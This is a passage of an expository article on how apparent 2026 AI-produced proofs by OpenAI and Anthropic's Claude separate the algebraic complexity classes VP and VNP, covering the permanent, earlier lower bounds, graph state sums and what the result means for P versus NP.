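# How OpenAI's preprint proves that VP and VNP are different

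## Algebraic circuits, the permanent and Valiant's conjecture

VP and VNP are classes of polynomials that serve as algebraic counterparts of P and NP. Roughly, VP contains the polynomials that a short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute, and VNP contains the sums of such polynomials over exponentially many cases. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the two classes differ.

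On 23 November 2026 Anthropic posted a proof of Valiant's conjecture by its model Claude, and a few hours later OpenAI posted its own, "VP and VNP are different". The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 put the gap at three hours and 47 minutes in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Both proofs show that the permanent, a close relative of the determinant, has no polynomial-size circuits over any field except those in which 1 + 1 = 0. Complexity theorists have regarded the conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). P versus NP itself was still open on 3 December, when Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered the two proofs.

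### Circuits, VP and VNP

An algebraic circuit computes a polynomial one arithmetic operation at a time. OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, a collection of results from August 2026, defines it as a finite directed graph without cycles. Its inputs are variables and constants, each internal gate adds, subtracts or multiplies two earlier values, and one gate is the output. Any intermediate result can be used in any number of later steps. The size of the circuit is the number of gates, not counting the inputs. Intermediate results may have any degree, and terms may cancel. The output must equal the target polynomial as a formal expression, which is stricter than agreeing with it at every point. For example, over the field with two elements, x² and x take the same values but are different polynomials.

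Reusing intermediate results can make a circuit much smaller. A circuit can compute x⁸ with three multiplications by squaring x, squaring the result and squaring again. A formula, which is a circuit without reuse, needs seven.

Complexity theory studies growth, so it considers families of polynomials f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. A family has circuits of "polynomial size" if the size of the smallest circuit for fₙ stays below some fixed power of n. The family belongs to VP if its number of variables and its degree also stay below fixed powers of n. The condition on degree excludes families such as x^(2ⁿ), which a circuit can compute with only n squarings.

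A family belongs to VNP if

f(x) = Σ g(x, e), summed over all e in {0,1}^m,

where m is polynomial in n and g is in VP. The extra variables e₁, …, e_m run through every combination of zeros and ones, so the sum has 2^m terms and nobody can afford to add them one at a time. Orzel, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum*, put the parallel with NP this way: P versus NP is about the power of "there exists a 0/1 string such that", and VP versus VNP is about the power of "sum over all 0/1 strings". Every VP family is in VNP trivially, with no extra variables at all. What Valiant's conjecture adds is that some of these exponential sums have no short cut.

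### The determinant and the permanent

The determinant of an n × n matrix A is a sum over all permutations σ of the numbers 1 to n:

det(A) = Σ sgn(σ) · a₁,σ(1) · a₂,σ(2) ⋯ aₙ,σ(n)

Each term takes one entry from every row and every column, and its sign is plus or minus according to the permutation. The permanent is the same sum with every sign made positive. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works out both for the matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9). Its six products are 1·5·9 = 45, 2·6·7 = 84, 3·4·8 = 96, 3·5·7 = 105, 2·4·9 = 72 and 1·6·8 = 48, and the last three have a minus sign in the determinant:

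det = 45 + 84 + 96 − 105 − 72 − 48 = 0

perm = 45 + 84 + 96 + 105 + 72 + 48 = 450

Written out like this, both have n! terms, which is more than 10¹⁸ for a 20 × 20 matrix. The determinant can be computed without writing out all these terms. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves it unchanged, so one can clear the entries below the diagonal and multiply the entries on it. In the example, subtracting 4 times the first row from the second and 7 times the first row from the third gives the new rows (0, −3, −6) and (0, −6, −12). One is twice the other, so the determinant is 0. The same two steps change the permanent from 450 to 72, so this method does not work for the permanent.

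This method, Gaussian elimination, uses division, which these circuits do not have. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points to Berkowitz's algorithm, which computes the determinant using only additions and multiplications and so puts it in VP.

For the permanent the best known method is still exponential. It rests on an identity of Ryser's, which in the 2 × 2 case reads

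x₁₁x₂₂ + x₁₂x₂₁ = (x₁₁ + x₁₂)(x₂₁ + x₂₂) − x₁₁x₂₁ − x₁₂x₂₂.

The product of the row sums contains the terms one wants, plus terms that take both entries from a single column, and the subtractions remove those. For general n, let e in {0,1}ⁿ mark a choice of columns. Then

perm(X) = Σ (−1)ⁿ · Πⱼ(1 − 2eⱼ) · Πᵢ(Σⱼ eⱼxᵢⱼ), summed over all e in {0,1}ⁿ.

The factor 1 − 2eⱼ is −1 for a chosen column and 1 otherwise, so it supplies the alternating sign. Each summand needs on the order of n² operations, so the permanent is in VNP, with m = n. Adding up the summands directly takes roughly 2ⁿ operations.

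### Why one polynomial decides the question

Valiant showed that the permanent is complete for VNP over every field of characteristic other than 2. (The characteristic is the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0, or 0 if no such number exists, as with the rational, real and complex numbers.) Completeness means that every family in VNP can be obtained by filling a matrix of polynomial size with variables and constants and taking its permanent. Filling in entries adds no gates to a circuit, so small circuits for the permanent would give small circuits for everything in VNP. Since the permanent is itself in VNP, VP and VNP differ exactly when the permanent is outside VP.

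Orzel and colleagues give what they consider the simplest proof of completeness, over fields of characteristic 0. It starts from the known fact that g in the definition of VNP can be a formula of polynomial size. A formula of size s equals the permanent of an (s + 1) × (s + 1) matrix of variables and constants, so every VNP polynomial is a sum of permanents over 0/1 values of some of the variables. The remaining step is to write this sum as one larger permanent.

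For this they first rearrange the sum so that each summation variable occupies just two entries of the matrix, which one can take to be the first two on the diagonal. Summing over that variable means adding the permanent with both entries set to 0 and the permanent with both set to 1. Write X₀ for the matrix with the zeros. Expanding the second permanent turns the total into

2·perm(X₀) + perm(X₀ without row and column 1) + perm(X₀ without row and column 2) + perm(X₀ without both).

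A 3 × 3 block of constants, joined to X₀ by two pairs of 1s, reproduces this. The whole block has permanent 2, the three smaller pieces that go with the other terms each have permanent 1, and the two unwanted combinations have permanent 0. Each summation variable therefore adds three rows and columns, so the matrix still has polynomial size after polynomially many of them.

All of this also holds for the determinant up to the last step, where Orzel and colleagues prove that adding a fixed number of rows is not enough. A determinant that equals the two-entry sum of an n × n determinant needs a matrix of size at least 2(n − 2), so removing one sum about doubles the matrix, and repeating this makes its size exponential. Like them, I don't consider this close to a proof of Valiant's conjecture, because it rules out reductions that remove the sums one at a time with a single building block but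 doesn't apply to cleverer ones.

Characteristic 2 is the exception. There 1 + 1 = 0, so −1 equals 1, the signs in the determinant disappear, and the permanent equals the determinant. The permanent is therefore in VP, which rules out the desired lower bound. The completeness proof also fails, because its 3 × 3 block contains the constants 1/2 and 3/2, and division by 2 is impossible in characteristic 2. Separating VP from VNP over these fields requires another polynomial in VNP, as 新智元 also points out.

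### Polynomials as tables of coefficients

One source of such polynomials is tensors. A tensor is a table of numbers with several indices, called legs; a matrix is a tensor with two legs. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, who derives VP ≠ VNP over every field from tensors attached to graphs, turns a table T with k legs into a polynomial by giving each leg its own block of variables:

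f(X) = Σ T(a₁, …, a_k) · X₁,a₁ · X₂,a₂ ⋯ X_k,a_k

Every term has one variable from each block, and the table lists the coefficients. The permanent has this form, with the rows of the matrix as the blocks. Its table has a 1 wherever the indices a₁, …, aₙ are all different and a 0 everywhere else. For a 3 × 3 matrix, the table has 27 entries, and six of them are 1. The determinant's table is nonzero in the same six places, but three of those entries are −1.

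The circuit size of a tensor is the size of the smallest circuit for its polynomial. The more familiar measure is rank, the least number of simple tensors that add up to the tensor, where the polynomial of a simple tensor is a product of linear forms, one for each block. Rank can be much larger than circuit size. For example, a circuit can compute the inner products of three separate pairs of vectors of length 100 and multiply them together in 599 operations. The corresponding tensor has rank 1,000,000, because a sum of simple tensors cannot reuse the inner products. A large rank therefore does not prove that circuits must be large, which is a good part of why lower bounds for circuits were so hard to find.

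### Lower bounds before November 2026

The permanent depends on n² variables, so a circuit computing it needs at least n² − 1 gates to join them into one output. Until August 2026, nobody had proved a lower bound that grows faster than n² for unrestricted circuits computing the permanent. Strassen and Baur proved slightly better bounds for other polynomials, such as sums of powers, in the 1970s and 1980s.

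OpenAI then proved that division-free circuits over the complex numbers need on the order of n² log log n gates to compute the n × n permanent. The proof relies on counting solutions of equations. Suppose the partial derivatives of a polynomial of degree d in k variables are simultaneously zero only at the origin. Setting the k derivatives equal to typical constants then gives a system with (d − 1)^k solutions. A circuit that computes the polynomial with L multiplications can be converted into one that computes all its derivatives with at most 3L multiplications. The new circuit can be written as at most 3L quadratic equations, which have at most 2^(3L) isolated solutions, so L is at least k·log₂(d − 1)/3. The hard part was obtaining such a polynomial from the permanent by substitution, with k of order n² and d of order log n.

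The explicit bound is (n²/144)·(log₂ log₂ n − 3) for n ≥ 2¹⁶, which exceeds the trivial bound of n² − 1 only when log₂ log₂ n is greater than about 147. Since k is at most n² and d is at most n, the method cannot give a bound above order n² log n, which is far short of one that grows faster than every power of n.

A second line of work compared the permanent with the determinant. Researchers studied how large a matrix must be for its determinant to equal the permanent of X, if its entries are linear expressions (constants allowed) in the entries of X. Mignon and Ressayre proved in 2004 that over fields of characteristic 0 the size is at least n²/2, and Grenet found matrices of size 2ⁿ − 1 that work. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Fortnow's website, by 7 October 2026 OpenAI's mathematics repository contained "A cubic permanent–determinant lower bound", which raised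 the lower bound from quadratic to cubic order.

Proving that the permanent can only be written as a determinant of superpolynomial size would not, on its own, have separated VP from VNP. The determinant has small circuits, so a lower bound on circuits for the permanent implies one on the size of the matrix. The reverse implication is weaker, because the known conversion turns a circuit of polynomial size into a determinant of quasipolynomial size, meaning n to a power that grows like a power of log n.

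Superpolynomial lower bounds were already known for circuits of constant depth, in which the longest chain of gates from input to output has a fixed length and each gate may take any number of inputs. Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas proved them over fields of characteristic 0 or large characteristic, and Forbes extended them to every field. At depth three, in characteristic 0, the bound for the permanent is n to a power of order √(log n). But the same bounds hold for the determinant, because the proofs use a polynomial for multiplying a chain of matrices that can be obtained from either the permanent or the determinant. The determinant nevertheless has small circuits when their depth is not fixed.

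These results use the rank method, which arranges the coefficients of a polynomial in a matrix. The proofs show that small circuits of the given kind always produce a matrix of low rank, while the target polynomial produces one of high rank. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (Garlík, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2026) counted the constant-depth bounds among the strongest unconditional ones then known, and showed that a fairly weak system of logic, roughly one that can reason about determinants, is enough to prove them. It also considered a conjecture that this system cannot prove superpolynomial bounds for general algebraic circuits. If the conjecture is true, no rank argument that stays within the system could have settled Valiant's question.

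## What the OpenAI preprint proves

Before November 2026 nobody had proved a lower bound above order n² log n for circuits that compute the permanent, according to 新智元. The 30-page preprint of 23 November gives one that overtakes every power of n. Over any field of characteristic other than 2, a circuit that computes the n × n permanent has at least

exp(c·(log n)^(5/4))

gates once n is large enough, where c is a positive constant. Aaronson writes this as exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))), where the Ω stands for the unspecified constant. Claude's paper has 4/3 in place of 5/4.

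The theorem covers circuits of any depth, with any constants from the field. The determinant has circuits of polynomial size, so no such bound can hold for it. The theorem therefore separates the two polynomials, which the constant-depth bounds could not do.

In characteristic 2 the permanent equals the determinant, and the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial can take the permanent's place. It is the permanent's sum restricted to permutations that form a single cycle. For a 3 × 3 matrix, only two of the six terms remain, x₁₂x₂₃x₃₁ + x₁₃x₂₁x₃₂. If xᵢⱼ stands for a road from town i to town j, each term is a round trip through all the towns. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that this family of polynomials is complete for VNP over every field.

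### How fast the bound grows

Since exp(log n) = n, the bound equals

n^(c·(log n)^(1/4)).

The exponent grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but the growth is very slow. With c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent is 2 at n = 2¹⁶ = 65,536. A matrix of that size has more than four billion entries, and the trivial bound of n² − 1 is still practically as good. The exponent reaches 3 at n = 2⁸¹ and 4 at n = 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. In general, the bound passes n^k when log₂ n exceeds (k/c)⁴, so a smaller c delays it a great deal. With c = 1/2, the exponent doesn't reach 2 until n = 2²⁵⁶.

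OpenAI improved the bound a day later in "Circuit lower bounds for Hamiltonian cycle and the permanent". According to Zhou, the new bound is exp(c·(log n)²/(log log n)²) and also holds for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial. The table gives each bound as a power of n, with base-2 logarithms and every constant set to 1. The last column does the same for the best known upper bound, about 2ⁿ.

| n | Lower bound, 23 November | Lower bound, 24 November | Upper bound |
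|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ | 2 | 1 | 2¹² |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 4 | 4 | 2²⁴⁸ |
| 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 8 | about 28 | 2⁴⁰⁸⁴ |

Both lower bounds are far below the upper bound, and neither rules out circuits of quasipolynomial size n^(log n). Valiant's conjecture is only that the permanent needs circuits of more than polynomial size. A proof that it needs exponential size would be a much stronger theorem.

### Circuits that only approximate the permanent

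新智元 reports that the preprint's bound also applies to border circuits. A border circuit can use a parameter ε in its constants, and even divide by it, and has to produce the target polynomial only in the limit as ε goes to 0. Over a field with no notion of distance, ε is a formal symbol, and the output must be the target polynomial plus terms that each contain a positive power of ε.

Approximation can be cheaper than exact computation. Suppose one wants to write x²y as a combination of cubes of linear expressions. Over the complex numbers two cubes are not enough, but

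((x + εy)³ − x³)/(3ε) = x²y + ε·xy² + ε²·y³/3,

and the right-hand side tends to x²y. So two cubes come as close to x²y as one likes without ever reaching it.

A lower bound for border circuits is stronger than one for ordinary circuits. Every ordinary circuit is a border circuit that doesn't use ε, so any lower bound on the size of border circuits also holds for ordinary circuits. A bound for ordinary circuits alone would not rule out small circuits that approximate the permanent arbitrarily well. The bound of 24 November applies to an even more permissive model, in which the output may also contain terms of other degrees, as long as the part of degree n approaches the permanent.

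OpenAI's Lean code, which runs to about 440,000 lines, covers the bound for exact circuits. The border bound is proved only in the paper. Valiant's conjecture requires only the exact bound, because VP is a class of polynomials with small exact circuits. Lean checks every inference, but not whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. To check that, someone has to read the final statement and the definitions of circuit, size and permanent, which make up a small part of the code.

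### Writing the permanent as a determinant

The permanent of the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. Changing only the sign of b gives a matrix whose determinant is also ad + bc.

Changing signs no longer works for 3 × 3 matrices. The signs of the entries in each of the determinant's three plus terms would have to multiply to 1, and those in each of its three minus terms to −1. Each group of three terms uses all nine entries exactly once, so the product of all nine signs would have to be both 1 and −1, which is impossible.

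A larger matrix gets around this. Akhmejanov (2014), in *Permanents*, the documentation of a software package, describes Grenet's construction, whose matrix of size 2ⁿ − 1 contains only 0, 1, −1 and single variables. OpenAI's theorem shows that no construction can bring the size down to a polynomial. The argument is short:

1. Suppose the permanent of an n × n matrix X equals the determinant of an m × m matrix B, whose entries are linear expressions in the entries of X, constants allowed.
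2. Computing one entry of B takes at most 2n² operations, so computing all of them takes at most 2m²n².
3. Berkowitz's algorithm then finds the determinant of B in at most m^a operations, for some fixed a.
4. The permanent has degree n and the determinant of B has degree at most m, so m is at least n. The whole circuit therefore has at most 2m⁴ + m^a gates, which is at most m^b for some fixed b.
5. By the theorem, m^b is at least exp(c·(log n)^(5/4)), so m is at least exp((c/b)·(log n)^(5/4)).

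Dividing by b changes only the constant, so the lower bound on the size of the matrix has the same form as the lower bound on the size of the circuit. The best earlier lower bound in OpenAI's collection was the cubic one from October.

This question was the first target of Geometric Complexity Theory, a programme that Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni began in 2001. They eventually wanted to resolve P versus NP, using algebraic geometry and representation theory, which studies symmetries using matrices. They considered all the polynomials that can be obtained from the m × m determinant by linear substitutions, along with the limits of such polynomials. If the permanent is not among them, it might be possible to show this using some symmetry property.

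The border bound matters here because the programme includes limits. If the permanent were a limit of determinants of size m, the five steps above would turn those determinants into a border circuit with at most m^b gates. So m must be superpolynomial in this version too, and the preprint answers the programme's first question in the form that Mulmuley and Sohoni preferred.

Aaronson notes that neither company's paper uses Geometric Complexity Theory. Fortnow finds essentially no algebraic geometry in Claude's paper, and writes on the Computational Complexity blog that he could not say what this means for the programme's future. Researchers had already proved that the symmetry obstructions the programme first relied on cannot give superpolynomial bounds. The programme's larger goal remains open, and the new theorem does little to show whether representation theory is a good way to reach it.

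### Why P versus NP stays open

Many experts regarded VP ≠ VNP as a prerequisite for P ≠ NP, according to Quanta Magazine. The field with three elements illustrates why. Two bits can store each element, and a fixed number of AND, OR and NOT gates can add or multiply two elements. A small algebraic circuit for the permanent over this field would thus give a small Boolean circuit that computes permanents modulo 3. A proof that no such Boolean circuit exists would therefore also have ruled out the small algebraic circuit.

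The argument doesn't work in reverse. A Boolean circuit can operate on individual bits in ways that don't correspond to addition or multiplication in the field. It also only has to give the right output on each input, whereas an algebraic circuit has to compute the permanent as a formal polynomial. A polynomial that has smaller circuits than the permanent and agrees with it on every matrix of zeros and ones would therefore not contradict OpenAI's theorem.

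The class #P consists of functions that count the solutions of an NP problem, and Valiant showed that computing the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones is as hard as any of them. On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives the Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP as the claim that some functions in #P have no Boolean circuits of polynomial size and depth of order (log n)². The depth is restricted because every family in VP has polynomial-size algebraic circuits of that depth. This counterpart is weaker than the claim that some NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits of any depth, but it still does not follow from the new theorem.

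Fortnow also gives an example of how much weaker algebraic circuits can be. Deciding whether some input makes a Boolean circuit output "true" is NP-complete, even if the circuit has only two layers of gates. The corresponding question for an algebraic circuit is whether its polynomial is nonzero. For a circuit from VP, a randomized algorithm can answer this quickly by trying random points. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a nonzero polynomial of degree d is zero at a random point with probability at most d/s if each coordinate is chosen at random from a set of s values. With s = 2d, the probability that a nonzero polynomial is zero in all of twenty independent trials is less than one in a million.

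Kabanets and Impagliazzo proved that a fast deterministic version of this test would imply either a lower bound for Boolean circuits or that the permanent has no polynomial-size algebraic circuits. Neither was known before November, so such a test would have been a breakthrough. Now that the second is a theorem, their result alone no longer implies anything about Boolean circuits.

A separate OpenAI result that week did lead to a Boolean lower bound. On 24 November OpenAI posted a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^(9/4) operations. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. The next day Daniel Weis used a theorem from the matrix multiplication paper to show that Boolean circuits need at least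 order N·(log N)^η gates to check that a list has no repeated entries, where N is the length of the list in bits and η is a positive constant. Zhou explains that this rules out linear-size circuits for some problems in P. Proving P ≠ NP through circuits would require a much larger, superpolynomial bound for a problem in NP.

Opinions differ on how much closer this brings a solution to P versus NP. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) relays comments from New Scientist. Tom Gur of Cambridge said the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques, while Varun Kanade of Oxford said P versus NP still needs new methods. Fortnow considers the problem far out of reach for both people and machines. Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time. He raised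 it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP, but would not guess whether a proof that P ≠ NP was a day or a year away.

### Separations over the real numbers

The permanent has more direct consequences for machines that compute with real numbers. In the model of Blum, Shub and Smale, a machine stores exact real numbers and performs each arithmetic operation or comparison in one step, however many digits are involved. The length of an input is how many numbers it contains (Prunescu, 2026, *A negative answer to the final question in "Les petits cailloux"*). Between two comparisons, such a machine only does arithmetic, so we can learn much more about it from bounds on algebraic circuits than we can about a Boolean circuit.

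samueleverett01, in *bss-permanent-separations*, a mostly AI-written repository with a Lean formalization, uses the permanent to separate several classes in this model. One of the results is NP_ℝ ≠ PAR_ℝ. A problem is in NP_ℝ if a machine can check a proposed solution, itself a list of real numbers, in polynomial time. PAR_ℝ contains the problems that exponentially many processors can solve in polynomial time when they work in parallel. A second result separates PAR_ℝ from Σ₂^ℝ, where the condition to check has the form "there are real numbers such that, for all further real numbers, …". The repository's description credits the permanent without naming either company's proof.

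These results leave open whether NP_ℝ equals P_ℝ, the class of problems that a single machine can solve in polynomial time. They also do not carry over to ordinary computers, which work on bits. Prunescu points out that a statement about P and NP for one set of basic operations need not hold for another, even when the numbers are the same.

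## The polynomials the proof works with: graph state sums

A simple rank argument does not distinguish the permanent from the determinant. Suppose we split the rows of an n × n matrix into two halves and arrange each polynomial's coefficients in a table, with a row for each choice of entries from the top half and a column for each choice from the bottom half. Both tables have the same rank, the number of ways to choose n/2 columns out of n, which is close to 2ⁿ.

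The recent proofs start from other polynomials, which Zhou calls graph state sums. He lists both 23 November papers among those that use them. The plan is to show that some family of graph state sums in VNP has no small circuits, and then to transfer the bound to the permanent, which is complete for VNP.

### Building a polynomial from a graph

A graph consists of vertices and edges that join pairs of vertices. For a fixed number q, a labelling gives each edge one of the labels 0 to q − 1.

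Each vertex has its own block of variables, one for every way to label the edges that meet there. A vertex with d edges therefore has q^d variables. Once every edge has a label, the labels around a vertex select one of its variables. Multiplying the selected variables over all vertices gives one term, and the graph state sum adds up the terms for all labellings:

Z(X) = Σ Πᵥ X_{v,a(v)}, summed over all labellings a,

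where a(v) is the list of labels on the edges at v.

For a single edge, each vertex has q variables, and the sum is u₀v₀ + u₁v₁ + … , the inner product of the vectors u and v. For a path of three vertices, the middle vertex has two edges and so q² variables, which form a matrix M. The sum is uᵀMv, where u and v are the vectors of variables at the two end vertices.

The degree of Z is the number of vertices, and the number of terms is q raised to the number of edges. Every term has coefficient 1, because the variables in a term determine the labels, so different labellings give different terms. Viewed as a tensor, Z has one leg for each vertex.

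### The triangle

Take a triangle with vertices A, B and C and two labels per edge. Let i be the label on the edge between C and A, j the label between A and B, and k the label between B and C. Every vertex has two edges and hence four variables, such as a₀₀, a₀₁, a₁₀ and a₁₁, which makes 12 variables in total. The three edges have 2³ = 8 labellings, so

Z = a₀₀b₀₀c₀₀ + a₀₀b₀₁c₁₀ + a₀₁b₁₀c₀₀ + a₀₁b₁₁c₁₀ + a₁₀b₀₀c₀₁ + a₁₀b₀₁c₁₁ + a₁₁b₁₀c₀₁ + a₁₁b₁₁c₁₁.

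If the variables at the three vertices form 2 × 2 matrices A, B and C, then Z is the sum of aᵢⱼbⱼₖcₖᵢ over all i, j and k. Summing over j and k gives the diagonal entries of ABC, and summing over i adds them up, so Z is the trace of ABC.

Computing the eight terms separately and adding them takes 23 operations. Computing AB first takes 12, and combining it with C takes 7 more, for a total of 19. The saving is larger with more labels, because fast matrix multiplication can then be used. According to Zhou, the triangle with q labels needs about q^(9/4) operations for large q, where 9/4 is again the matrix multiplication exponent. Since the polynomial has N = 3q² variables, this is only about N^(9/8) operations.

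The graph has to grow to give a superpolynomial bound. For a fixed graph, however many labels it has, computing each term of its state sum separately takes a number of operations proportional to q raised to the number of edges, which is at most a fixed power of the number of variables.

### Why these sums lie in VNP

The sum in the definition of VNP runs over strings of zeros and ones, whereas a graph state sum runs over labels. The remedy is to write the labels in binary. For the triangle with two labels, i, j and k are already bits, and the four variables at A can go into the expression

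a₀₀(1 − i)(1 − j) + a₀₁(1 − i)j + a₁₀i(1 − j) + a₁₁ij.

Setting i = 0 and j = 1 leaves only a₀₁. Multiplying this expression by the corresponding ones for B and C gives a polynomial g in the 12 variables and three bits, and summing g over the eight settings of the bits gives Z.

Zhou proves the general case in the same way. A label from a set of q takes ⌈log₂ q⌉ bits. Each variable is multiplied by a product of factors z or 1 − z, one for each bit around its vertex. This product equals 1 if the bits encode that variable's labels and 0 otherwise. If q is not a power of 2, some bit strings stand for no label, such as 11 when there are three labels. An assignment that uses such a string contributes nothing to the sum, because it makes the expression at a neighbouring vertex 0. Every labelling has exactly one encoding, which matters in characteristic 2 because a term that appeared twice would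 vanish.

A vertex with n_v variables has at most 2·log₂ n_v bits around it, so the product for each variable is short. The circuit for g has size of order N log N, where N is the total number of variables, and the degree of g and the number of bits are no larger than that. These bounds depend on the graph only through N, so the number of vertices and the number of labels can grow together. Any family of graph state sums with polynomially many variables is therefore in VNP.

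### From state sums to the permanent

Suppose that graph state sums with N variables need circuits of size at least exp(c·(log N)^(5/4)). By completeness, such a sum equals the permanent of an m × m matrix of variables and constants, with m at most N^b for some fixed b. So a circuit for the m × m permanent also has at least exp(c·(log N)^(5/4)) gates. Since log N is at least (log m)/b, that is at least

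exp(c·b^(−5/4)·(log m)^(5/4)).

The change in the number of variables affects only the constant, not the exponent 5/4. With b = 4, the constant shrinks by a factor of about 5.7, so log m has to be 1,024 times as large before the bound exceeds a given power of m.

The transfer would fail if the matrix had quasipolynomial size. If m were N^(log N), then log N would be the square root of log m, and the bound would be only exp(c·(log m)^(5/8)), which is less than m.

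The state sums give matrices of only certain sizes. Placing an m × m matrix in the corner of a larger one, with ones on the rest of the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, leaves the permanent unchanged, so the n × n permanent is at least as hard as every smaller one. The gaps between the available sizes therefore matter little, provided that log N grows by at most a constant factor from one graph to the next.

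In characteristic 2, the proof transfers the bound from the same state sums to the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial. This is an advantage of starting from graph state sums, whose definition involves no signs or division.

### Why the graph must be hard to cut

Divide the vertices of a graph into two groups, and suppose that c edges run between them. If one fixes the labels on these crossing edges, the rest of the sum splits into a factor for each side:

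Z = Σ P_b · Q_b, summed over the q^c labellings b of the crossing edges.

Here P_b uses only variables from the first group and Q_b only variables from the second. Each term of P_b determines the crossing labels b, so no two of the P_b share a term, and the same is true of the Q_b. The table of coefficients, with monomials in the first group as rows and monomials in the second as columns, therefore has rank exactly q^c. This is the flattening rank across the cut, and for a graph state sum we can find it by counting the crossing edges.

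If few edges cross, the formula above also gives a small circuit. For example, the state sum of a cycle of k vertices is the trace of a product of k matrices of size q × q. It has q^k terms, but a circuit can multiply the matrices one after another in fewer than 2kq³ operations. The polynomial has N = kq² variables, so 2kq³ is at most 2N^(3/2) for every k. Cutting the cycle into two arcs severs only two edges, so it is enough to pass q² partial results from one arc to the other.

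One cut with high flattening rank does not force a large circuit either. The earlier product of three inner products is the state sum of three separate edges with q = 100. A cut that separates the ends of every edge crosses all three and has flattening rank 100³. But a cut that keeps each edge whole crosses none, so a small circuit can compute the inner products one at a time.

The cuts that matter are roughly balanced, with at least a third of the vertices on each side. In a circuit where each gate's polynomial has one variable from every vertex in some set and none from the others, we can start at the output and keep moving back to the input of higher degree. At a multiplication, that input has at least half the gate's degree, so the first gate we reach with degree at most 2k/3 has degree greater than k/3. The vertices in that gate's set form one side of a balanced cut.

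If all parts of the circuit used the same balanced cut, the flattening rank would show that the circuit needs at least q^c products, because the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. Garlík and colleagues say the rank method depends on this property. But different parts of a circuit can use different cuts, and each part can have low rank across its own cut, so the lower bounds have to control different cuts simultaneously, as Zhou says. If a graph has even one balanced cut that few edges cross, the circuit can start by splitting the graph there. A graph that can be split repeatedly with few edges crossing each cut, such as a path or a tree with few edges at each vertex, has small circuits.

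Such graphs are still useful against weaker models. "Paths, trees and grids separate Valiant's hierarchy", which OpenAI posted on 24 November, uses their state sums to separate formulas from algebraic branching programs, and branching programs from VNP. (Branching programs are roughly as powerful as products of polynomially many matrices of polynomial size.)

Adding edges makes a graph harder to cut, but it also adds variables. In a star, where one central vertex has an edge to each of the others, the centre alone has as many variables as the whole sum has terms, so even computing the terms one by one doesn't take many operations relative to N. A wheel is a star with an added cycle through the outer vertices. According to Zhou, a wheel with eight or more spokes still needs only about q to the power of the number of spokes in operations, which is close to the number of variables at the centre.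 A useful graph therefore has to spread its edges over all the vertices.

### Choosing the graph and the number of labels

Expanders do this with few edges. Each vertex of an expander has a bounded number of edges, say three, yet every balanced cut crosses a number of edges proportional to the number of vertices. Zhou attributes the use of expanders to Claude's paper and to OpenAI's paper on paths, trees and grids, and does not mention the 23 November preprint there. The parameters below are his own and lead to a stronger bound than the preprint's.

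Let the graph have k vertices and let q = 2^w, so that each label has w bits. The flattening rank of an expander across a balanced cut is then 2 to a power of order wk. The estimate for the logarithm of the circuit size is smaller, because it must handle all the balanced cuts together. It has a main term of order w√k, minus an error of order k·√w·(log k)^(1/4). The main term exceeds the error only if w is at least a large constant times k·√(log k), so an expander needs labels with more bits than the graph has vertices.

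Zhou uses the complete graph, in which every pair of vertices has an edge. This graph is explicit, and at least about 2k²/9 edges now cross any balanced cut. The main term rises to order w·k^(3/2) and the error to order k^(3/2)·√w·(log k)^(1/4), so labels of order √(log k) bits are enough.

| | Expander | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|
| Edges at each vertex | bounded | k − 1 |
| Edges across a balanced cut | order k | order k² |
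| Bits per label | order k·√(log k) | order √(log k) |
| log N, for N variables | order k·√(log k) | order k·√(log k) |
| log of the number of terms | order k²·√(log k) | order k²·√(log k) |

The two graphs come out the same in the last two rows, because the expander makes up for its missing edges with longer labels. In both cases the lower bound is

exp(c·(log N)^(3/2)/(log log N)^(1/4)).

The transfer above gives a bound of the same form for the permanent, with exponent 3/2. This exponent is larger than the preprint's 5/4 and the 4/3 in Claude's paper, but OpenAI's bound of 24 November is stronger.

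For example, in a complete graph with 16 vertices and two bits per label, each vertex has 15 edges and 2³⁰ variables, so N = 2³⁴, about 17 billion. The sum has 2²⁴⁰ terms. The proof needs a larger constant in the number of bits, so the numbers there are even larger.

With these parameters, computing all the terms separately takes about exp(C·(log N)²/√(log log N)) operations for some constant C. The polynomials therefore have circuits of quasipolynomial size, so even a sharper argument could not prove an exponential lower bound. Shorter labels on an expander would raise this upper bound, since with a single bit per label the number of terms is exponential in N. But the error would then exceed the main term, and the estimate would give no lower bound.

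## How spectral prices measure a tensor across many cuts

The product of three inner products has a small circuit, although one of its balanced cuts has high flattening rank. But another balanced cut has rank 1, so one might hope that a polynomial is hard whenever all its balanced cuts have high rank. A polynomial from Zhou's paper shows that this isn't true either:

f = (a·b)(c·d) + (a′·d′)(b′·c′)

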